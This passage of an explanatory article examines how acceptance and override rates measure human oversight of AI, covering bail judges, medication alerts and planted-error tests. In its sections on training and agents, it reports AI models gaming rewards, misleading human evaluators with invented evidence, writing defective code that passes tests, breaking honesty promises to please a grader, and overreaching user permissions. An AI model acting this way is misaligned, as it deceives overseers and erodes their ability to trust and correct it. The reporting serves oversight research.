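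The reason for a code change also matters. An earlier study by Xia and Miller found that agents' code was replaced about as often as human code but needed more changes to fix defects. Rahman and colleagues found that the result about defects depended on how the analysis sorted changes by purpose. A line may last a year because it is excellent or because nobody uses the feature it belongs to, and it may change after a week because it contains a mistake or because the project has grown.

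### What happens when acceptance becomes a training target

So far, the AI has had no stake in the count. This changes when a company trains its model to get more acceptances. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company behind the code editor Cursor did this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The company used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more of a numerical reward. In a simplified version of the scheme, Tab earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is q, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

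0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The acceptance rate rose because Tab showed fewer suggestions that people would have rejected. This distracts programmers less, but it doesn't show that the accepted code got better.

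Companies have found that targeting a high acceptance rate can backfire. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that a heavy focus on acceptance could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub also began to optimise for the number of characters that users accept and keep. An early version of its new training method produced overlong suggestions full of unnecessary comments, so GitHub added a penalty for those.

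Cursor later trained Composer, its coding agent, on signals from users' responses. In one test, its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, also describes how the model at one point learned to exploit the reward by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The company noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Similarly, an insurer's system could raise its acceptance rate by making no recommendation on difficult claims, without becoming more accurate on the rest.

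A model can also learn to make its mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this early on in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward approximates people's judgements of a model's answers. One model answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

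After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, depending on the task and the reward, but correctness barely changed. On reading questions, one of the rewards led to a fall in the detection rate on wrong answers from 59% to 35%. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to use. In the acceptance formula, acceptance rose because detection fell while accuracy stayed about the same.

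The models were weak by current standards, and the time limits made checking harder. And for programming, the model earned its reward by passing two simple tests that stood in for human checks. Still, nobody had instructed either model to mislead anyone.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined whether training leads a model to do what it believes its grader rewards. While the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, which made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows how much the model's beliefs about the grader affect what it does.

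They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to complete a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Beliefs about the grader therefore influenced the model more later in training, although the trend varied between tests.

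This work shows that a model's good behaviour under a grader can depend on what the model predicts the grader will reward. The grader was an automated process, so the result doesn't show that models trained on users' clicks will try to deceive those users. If a company uses people's approvals as the reward, those approvals are weak evidence that the model's aims match the company's.

Careless approval could make this worse. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that tired reviewers may approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and that training on those approvals would teach the system to produce more such output. They present this as a risk and don't demonstrate it in a working system. They propose auditing approvals against independent measures of how well people are checking. An insurer that retrains its system on clerks'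 decisions would therefore need to determine the right answer for a sample of approved claims, including some that no clerk had questioned.

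## Override rates, and whether overrides improve decisions

Every recommendation that a person neither accepts nor edits is an override, so the override rate is as ambiguous as the acceptance rate. If clerks reject 40% of an AI's recommendations, they may be alert, the system may be poor, or they may distrust a good system. To tell which, someone has to check how many overrides were right. Researchers have done this for medication alerts in hospitals, and have attempted it for bail decisions, where it is much harder.

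### Medication alerts in hospitals

When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software may show an alert, for example because the patient is allergic to the drug or takes another drug that interacts with it. The alert recommends changing the prescription, and a doctor who goes ahead anyway overrides it.

Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Doctors overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate, which roughly means corrective. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, break the hospital's figures down by type of alert. The last column below is the product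 of the first two figures, assuming that the reviewed overrides were typical.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 81.9% | 96.5% | 3 |
| Drug interaction | 68.2% | 62.0% | 26 |
| Duplicate drug | 51.9% | 98.0% | 1 |

Nearly all the overrides of allergy alerts were right, so at least 79 of every 100 allergy alerts were unnecessary, which is a fault in the software. Doctors overrode a smaller share of the interaction alerts, but made about nine times as many inappropriate overrides. A manager who saw only the override rates would probably worry most about the allergy alerts.

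For some types of alert, the share of overrides judged appropriate was far below the 60% average. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden*, reviewers found only 2.2% of overrides appropriate for alerts about kidney function and 26.4% for alerts about the patient's age.

Two groups of doctors can have almost the same override rate for opposite reasons. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for people with weak kidneys, close to the 81.9% for allergy alerts. Reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. The 40 prescribers who got more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among those who got fewer. The prescribers who got more alerts may have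 grown tired of them or known their patients better. The reviews give little support to the second explanation, because they found that the most frequent overriders were slightly less likely to be right.

More recent research has not narrowed the range. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another. Only five of the 44 studies examined patient outcomes. In the earlier review by Poly and colleagues, five of the 23 studies did, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm from drugs.

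Reviewers usually judge an override by reading the patient's chart, checking guidelines and considering the reason the doctor gave. They agree closely with one another, which shows that they apply their criteria consistently but not that the criteria are right. The doctor's reason is weak evidence. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons, and a doctor can choose it from a menu without reading the alert. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that such reasons are of little use for telling whether doctors are tired of alerts.

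An appropriate override also doesn't prove that the doctor checked the alert. If 80 of every 100 alerts are unnecessary, a doctor who dismisses every alert unread will be right 80% of the time, just as the corrective share of reviewer B's random rejections matched the AI's error rate. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter.

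Hospitals can also change the override rate by redesigning the alert. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. Part of the difference may be due to which problems the hospital assigned to each level, but a reminder is also much easier to ignore.

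A reviewer who accepts a recommendation may later reverse that decision. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* notes that many doctors who had followed an alert later prescribed the same drug again. The researchers counted a repeat prescription within 48 hours as an override. It would appear as an acceptance in a log that recorded only the first response.

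### The selective labels problem

A reviewer with the patient's chart can often tell whether an allergy alert was wrong, but a prediction of what someone will do is harder to judge.

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant while the case is pending. In some courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. The court learns how released defendants behave but, as with the inmates in Catalonia's prisons, it doesn't learn what detained defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or "label".

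Ignoring the missing outcomes can make a good judge look useless. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, 20 of whom would commit a crime if released. Following every recommendation would therefore result in a crime rate of 20%. The judge instead detains ten of them, including eight of the 20, so 12 of the 90 people released commit a crime, or 13%. An analyst who evaluates the algorithm's recommendations using only people with known outcomes will also get 13%, and will wrongly conclude that the judge's overrides made no difference.

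### How Angelova, Dobbie and Yang evaluated bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges there usually made their decision before the hearing, using a report that contained the algorithm's risk scores and recommendation. The report also included information the algorithm didn't use, such as details of the charges and signs of mental illness.

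The algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants, and judges released 54% of them. Judges also detained 12% of the people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. The overall override rate was 18%, and more than half of the overrides were detentions, so no one could observe how those defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers tested two extreme assumptions, that every detained defendant would have behaved well and that every one would have behaved badly. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

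The researchers had to separate poor predictions from a preference for leniency. A judge might agree with the algorithm about who is riskiest but want to release more people, and would then override it without making any error of prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The researchers then calculated

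difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

The misconduct rate is the share of released defendants who miss a court date or are arrested for a new crime. A positive difference means the judge was worse than the algorithm at choosing whom to release.

The misconduct rate among people a judge released comes from court records, but the rate under the algorithm has to be estimated because it would release some people whom judges detained. The researchers used the fact that the court assigned cases to whichever judge was on duty, so judges working the same kind of shift saw similar defendants. If a judge released everyone below a certain risk score, court records would show the whole group's misconduct rate. Many judges came close to this. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate of the people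 released, fitted a straight line, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a range of risk scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

At the same release rates, the misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points higher among people the judges released than among those the algorithm would have released. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but this estimate is much less certain than the 90% figure, with an uncertainty range of roughly 41% to 97%.

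The comparison with random release is based on the finding that judges, on average, seem to have detained people who were safer than those they released. Of the people judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. If judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these rates imply that about 9% of those they detained would have committed misconduct if released. The 9% could easily be off by several points, because the 14.7% is itself an estimate. Releasing everyone would still have led to slightly more misconduct in total, about 15 cases per 100 defendants instead of 13, because more people would have been free to commit it.

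The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often for defendants with similar risk scores. With only 62 judges, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but override rates would have given a court little help in identifying its best or worst judges. Experience, gender, race and political affiliation didn't predict performance either. Only a background in law enforcement did, and judges with that background were less likely to be in the better group.

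The better judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each group's release decisions from the information the first algorithm used. The better judges outperformed the predictions of their own decisions, so the extra information they considered must have helped. The worse judges did worse than the predictions of theirs, which suggests that the extra information only made their decisions more erratic. In a survey, the better judges placed more weight on mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, and the worse judges placed more weight on demographic factors such as race.

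The worse judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that after these judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 points over their next few work periods. The better judges' rate barely changed after such cases.

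Luck can't easily explain the differences between judges, because their results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. But the estimate for any single judge was usually too imprecise to show whether they did better or worse than the algorithm. The court could conclude that most of its judges should override less, without knowing exactly which ones.

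When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. This weighting allows for the possibility that judges accepted, for instance, more missed court dates in order to prevent violent crime. Under that city's law, judges were also supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the algorithm's target is a fair standard there. It would be less fair for sentencing, where judges may legitimately pursue several aims.

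The result also depends on extending the line to defendants whom few judges released. In a more cautious analysis, the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### A randomised trial of bail recommendations

Angelova and colleagues compared the decisions of judges who saw the recommendations with those of the algorithm alone, but didn't test whether seeing a recommendation improved a judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. The judge chose between release without a deposit and cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out.

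Random assignment solves part of the selective labels problem. Suppose 70 of every 100 defendants would commit no new crime if released without a deposit. Because chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, that number should be about the same in both groups. If the judge releases 55 of the 70 when there is no recommendation and 60 when there is one, needless cash bail must have fallen from 15 cases to 10. The researchers can calculate this drop of 5 without knowing the 70, by comparing how many people in each group were released without a deposit and committed no new crime.

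In an analysis of interim data on 1,891 cases, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with the algorithm 5.6 percentage points more often when the recommendation was visible, but the share of wrong decisions stayed the same.

The researchers also compared the judge with the algorithm alone. This comparison was less precise because the algorithm never made the final decision, so they could only calculate the best and worst results it might have had. Even so, they found that the algorithm would have required cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did. By their calculations, the judge did better than the algorithm if a needless demand for cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who went on to commit a crime. Below that ratio, neither was clearly better.

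This result may not contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with the algorithm's actual recommendations, which were harsher, so the judge could do better simply by being more lenient. Angelova and colleagues removed that advantage by comparing judges and algorithm at the same release rate. The Wisconsin judge might have looked worse under that method, and Angelova and colleagues' judges might have looked better if they had been given credit for releasing more people. The studies also covered different algorithms and courts, and 10% of the judges in the larger study did better than the algorithm.

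### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

People have a better chance of correcting an algorithm when they can see the facts it got wrong. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating the cases with the highest risk of a child being removed from home.

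The county later discovered that a technical fault had returned some of the tool's inputs as zero, so staff saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. The fault was an accidental test of whether people notice errors in real cases when they don't know they are being tested.

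Staff declined to investigate 34% of the cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation. They declined 43% of the cases that it marked by mistake. They were therefore more likely to override a wrong mark than a right one, but the difference was modest, with a d′ of a little over 0.2.

Staff did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families in the first group, but only 15% in the second. These outcomes exist only for the cases that staff investigated, so they can't show how many of the other families needed help.

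Staff may have decided from the phone call and the family's records and paid little attention to the score, rather than noticing when it was wrong. Among cases that should have had the mandatory mark, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. But they didn't ignore the tool altogether, since the share of these high-risk cases they investigated rose from 58% before they had the tool to 71% afterwards.

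De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff coped well partly because they could still look up the correct records in the county's database and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who have only worked with the score might be less able to do without it. The researchers counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the tool should have displayed. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor prediction, and the study doesn't show how well staff would catch that kind of error.

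An insurer's clerk could be in a similar position if the system misread an invoice amount and the clerk had the invoice on screen. If the system had the right facts but drew a poor conclusion, the clerk would have to predict better than the system, which only a minority of the bail judges did.

### Reasons that help people choose when to override

A field experiment in lending suggests that showing people an algorithm's reasons can help them override it in the right cases. *The Power of Disagreement* reports the experiment, in which loan evaluators worked with a highly accurate algorithm and only some could see the main factors behind its recommendations. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, said in a 2026 interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that evaluators who saw the factors didn't override the algorithm much more often, but their overrides were more selective and more likely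 to improve the decision.

The factors helped because they sometimes contradicted each other or didn't fit the case, which gave evaluators who noticed a reason to doubt that particular recommendation. Evaluators also disagreed with the algorithm simply because they assessed loans differently, but those disagreements didn't improve decisions. The effect of disagreement in the experiment was also nonlinear, and Lu said that too much of it made decisions worse.

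According to Lu, collaboration reduced the number of good applicants the lender rejected, without significantly increasing the number of risky loans it approved. The override rate changed little, so a bank that looked only at that rate might have concluded that showing the reasons was pointless.

The amount of other information people have also seems to matter. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information about the applicant and the machine's explanations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied the records of a small-business lender and found that loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used "soft" information, which is hard to put into a database. Like the better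 bail judges, these officers had useful information that the system lacked. Officers added less profit when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms.

Explanations can also prompt overrides that are no better than the ones people would otherwise make. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl in which an AI predicted from short biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants read the biographies and could override the AI. Some saw explanations that highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", and others saw ones that highlighted words related to gender, such as "he" or "she".

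People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others. A prediction based partly on the word "she" may still be right, so the highlighting gave people a reason to distrust the system's method but no way to identify which predictions were wrong. In the lending experiment, by contrast, a contradiction among the factors pointed to a problem with that particular recommendation.

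An organisation that wanted to demonstrate human oversight could easily prefer the gender explanations, because they produced more overrides. If it is worried about discrimination, it may have good reason not to use a model that relies on gender, however accurate. But it would then need to change the model, because the extra overrides from suspicious reviewers did not make the decisions fairer.

### What it costs a person to override

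People may follow a recommendation they doubt because overriding it is risky for them. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* gives the examples of a judge who is reluctant to overrule a high-risk assessment and a doctor who fears the consequences of departing from a recommended procedure. In the paper's model, a recommendation changes people's preferences as well as their beliefs, because it becomes the default and departing from it has a downside.

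Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright concludes that this is consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge may get less of the blame if an algorithm had recommended release. Judges could then accept more recommendations without finding the algorithm more convincing or checking its advice.

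Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam ran an experiment in which workers could follow an AI's advice or make their own decision, and managers then adjusted the workers' bonuses. According to BlueSky Thinking's *Workers Are Punished For Overriding AI Decisions*, managers cut the bonuses of workers who had ignored the AI, even when those workers had made better decisions.

A penalty like this changes how sure a worker must be before overriding. Suppose a clerk earns a bonus b for each right decision and loses k for each override, whether or not the override was right. If q is the chance that the AI is wrong about a yes-or-no claim, following the AI earns the clerk (1 − q)b on average, and overriding it earns qb − k. The clerk gains by overriding only when

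q > ½ + k/(2b)

Without a penalty, the clerk should override whenever the AI is more likely wrong than right. If the bonus is ten euros and the penalty is four, the clerk should override only when the AI's chance of being wrong is above 70%. The clerk will therefore knowingly approve every recommendation that has a 50% to 70% chance of being wrong.

The penalty would make the clerk override only in the clearest cases, which would lower the override rate and raise the share of overrides that correct an error. More errors would get through, but a manager could read both changes as signs that the AI had improved and that the clerk had become better at judging when to override.

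Rewarding overrides as proof of expertise would create the opposite problem, because clerks would have a reason to reject good recommendations in order to look skilled. It is better to reward the quality of the final decision, whether or not it matches the AI's advice. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers' soft information was worth more when the lender judged them on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved. Quality is easier to reward in lending than in many other jobs because bad loans eventually default, but the lender can't see whether the applicants its officers rejected would have repaid.

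## Planted errors in AI work awaiting approval

The people in the chatbot experiments answered questions themselves and could consult an AI. The clerk's job is closer to approving finished work, where the AI has already written the code or chosen the command and a person decides whether to allow it. Researchers have also used planted errors to test this kind of review.

### A dangerous command among the permission prompts

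Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested how often people stop a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew the session was an evaluation, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring.

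Testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 15.8%). They rejected about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier, the AI model that checks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers rejected six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures:

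| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, the share stopped would have risen only from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same ones. An insurer that puts a clerk behind an automatic check should expect some of this overlap, and the clerk may be least likely to catch the errors that the software missed.

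### Why a tester might approve a dangerous command

Some testers probably approved the command without reading it. Others may have read it without seeing the danger, or seen the danger and approved it anyway because nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. With so little at stake, checking wasn't worth even a few seconds. People working on their own code have more to lose and may well catch more than 13.6%. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual, but they had no reason to think the evaluation was about permission prompts.

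Fatigue or habit could explain why detection fell from 17% to 5% during a session. The lack of a stake doesn't, since testers had no more to lose at the start than at the end. The fall could also reflect differences between people, if those who click through prompts quickly also get through more of them. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, so the fall may overstate how much any one person's attention declined.

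Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven would catch every such command and the rest none, or that every tester would catch about one in seven. Finding the careful people and giving them the review work would help only in the first case.

Anthropic has an interest in promoting auto mode, which is more reason to doubt the comparison with the classifier than to doubt the count of 143. The company chose the commands, and the comparison covers only dangerous ones, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, but it does not report how many of those blocks were mistakes.

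### Comparing 13.6% with the ordinary rejection rate

If the testers rejected 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code's users do, they were more than four times as likely to reject a dangerous command as an ordinary one. That would give a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 1.5, which would mean they could tell the two apart to some extent but were very reluctant to reject anything.

However, the 3% comes from real users, who were doing different work from the testers. Real users have often switched off prompts for routine commands, and they sometimes reject a safe command because they want the job done another way. The testers had less reason to care how the job was done, so they may have rejected fewer ordinary prompts. Their d′ was about 1.5 if they rejected 0.5% of ordinary prompts, but only 0.2 if being under evaluation made them reject 10%. The testers' rejection rate for ordinary prompts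 in the same sessions would settle this, but Anthropic hasn't published it.

Those figures would also show what changed during a session. If testers rejected 3% of ordinary prompts throughout, their d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, so they became much worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. But if their rejection rate for ordinary prompts fell from 3% to 0.5%, their d′ stayed at about 0.9, and they only became more reluctant to reject. A company might shorten sessions in the first case and make it easier to reject a prompt in the second.

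### Unrequested actions by an AI assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* measured rejections of both necessary actions and overreach. People who didn't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 11 actions that the day's tasks required and seven that were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

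The 34 people who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the required actions, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. They took an average of 142 seconds in total, about eight seconds per action. Quick decisions can therefore be fairly accurate, at least under easy conditions. Overreach made up more than a third of the actions, and each prompt described in plain language what the assistant would do, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. People had no other work to do, and the session had far fewer than 50 prompts.

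Detection also depended heavily on the action. Of the 34 people, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. The researcher counted the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many people would be glad of it, so approving it was not necessarily an error by the user's standard. Excluding the phone call, people blocked 68% of the overreach.

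Another group of 44 people saw prompts for only ten of the 18 actions, because an AI model had already allowed the other eight. The model sent them all seven overreach actions, which made up 70% of their prompts, compared with 39% for people who saw all 18 actions. Anyone who took this into account should have rejected more readily, but the group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no more than the people who saw every action. An insurer that sends its clerks only the claims its software finds suspicious can't assume that they will be more suspicious of those claims.

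The 35 people who wrote standing rules mostly used them to postpone the decision. They could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among the people who decided on every action and 46% among those who saw only what the AI model had passed on to them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead among people with standing rules, they explicitly approved 133. They still felt about as much in control as the others.

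### Faulty code that passes its tests

A fault in finished code can take more work to find than one in a single-line command. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each used an AI agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was right on two tasks, wrong on two where it failed the supplied tests, and wrong on two where it passed them. The researchers call this last kind of error a silent defect. The instructions said that the tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

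Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but running the supplied example again would not.

The researchers traced what people did on each task, so they could see where checking had failed on the 43 tasks where the defect survived:

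| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Looked for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

People went beyond the required tests on 37 of the 43 tasks, so the fact that 61% of the defects survived doesn't mean people weren't checking. A reminder to check the code might have helped on the other six tasks, but on most of the 37, people needed to know what to check. Asking the agent to look over its own work counted as a general check unless the person named something specific to examine.

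People seldom knew that they had missed something. On 34 of the 43 tasks, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, and on average they were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. Time was a better guide to whether they had caught it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, which a measure of effort based on keystrokes would have missed.

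More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company that picks reviewers from its most frequent users of AI may be selecting for experience that doesn't help them fix defects.

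Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but chose them better and were better at recognising what the results meant. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks and failed one, said this suggested "a trap in the questions". Participants may have improved because they learned from the feedback how to check, or because they now knew there were defects to find. An insurer that plants errors and reports the results to its clerks would be equally unsure why any improvement occurred.

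People also seemed more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after code that had failed its tests, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is suggestive at best.

Success varied from 8% on the hardest defect to 75% on the easiest, a difference that hadn't shown up in the pilot sessions. The overall 39% would have been quite different with another set of defects. Anthropic's result may also depend on which dangerous commands it used. The interval from 11.6% to 15.8% accounts for chance variation in which testers took part, but not for the choice of commands, which could matter much more.

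### When people are asked to look for errors

People can also miss faults when finding them is the whole task. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to assess assertions written by an AI. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true at that point in the program, such as that an account balance is not negative. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. If each assessment was a verdict of correct or incorrect, their detection rate was 49%, their false rejection rate was 26% and their d′ was about 0.6.

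The programmers were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement, and plain-language explanations of the assertions didn't help overall. Reflexive clicking is an unlikely cause, because the programmers had come specifically to judge the assertions. Testers who read every one of Anthropic's prompts might also have missed some of the dangerous commands, though probably fewer, because those commands were meant to be obvious.

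When people do check, they may rely on the AI's account of its own work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* examined an agent's natural errors rather than planted ones, with 12 people in each of its three studies. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. One participant, who used the agent to order food, believed its log, which listed three items in the shopping cart, although the browser showed only two. A clerk approving invoices would make the same mistake by reading the system's summary instead of the invoice itself.

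### Planted flaws in papers written by people

People also miss most planted errors when no machine is involved, so deference to machines may not explain such misses. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, and every reviewer received all three over the course of the study. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% overall.

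These reviewers had expertise and weeks to do the work, and they had not seen an AI judgment that the papers were sound. They also knew that the papers were part of a study. An earlier trial at the same journal, in which researchers put eight errors into one paper, had a similar result. The 221 reviewers found a median of two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

A programmer who misses a defect in an AI's code may therefore be no more deferential than a journal reviewer. None of the tests with commands or code also presented the same flawed work as a human's, so they can't show that deference to the AI caused people to miss the errors.

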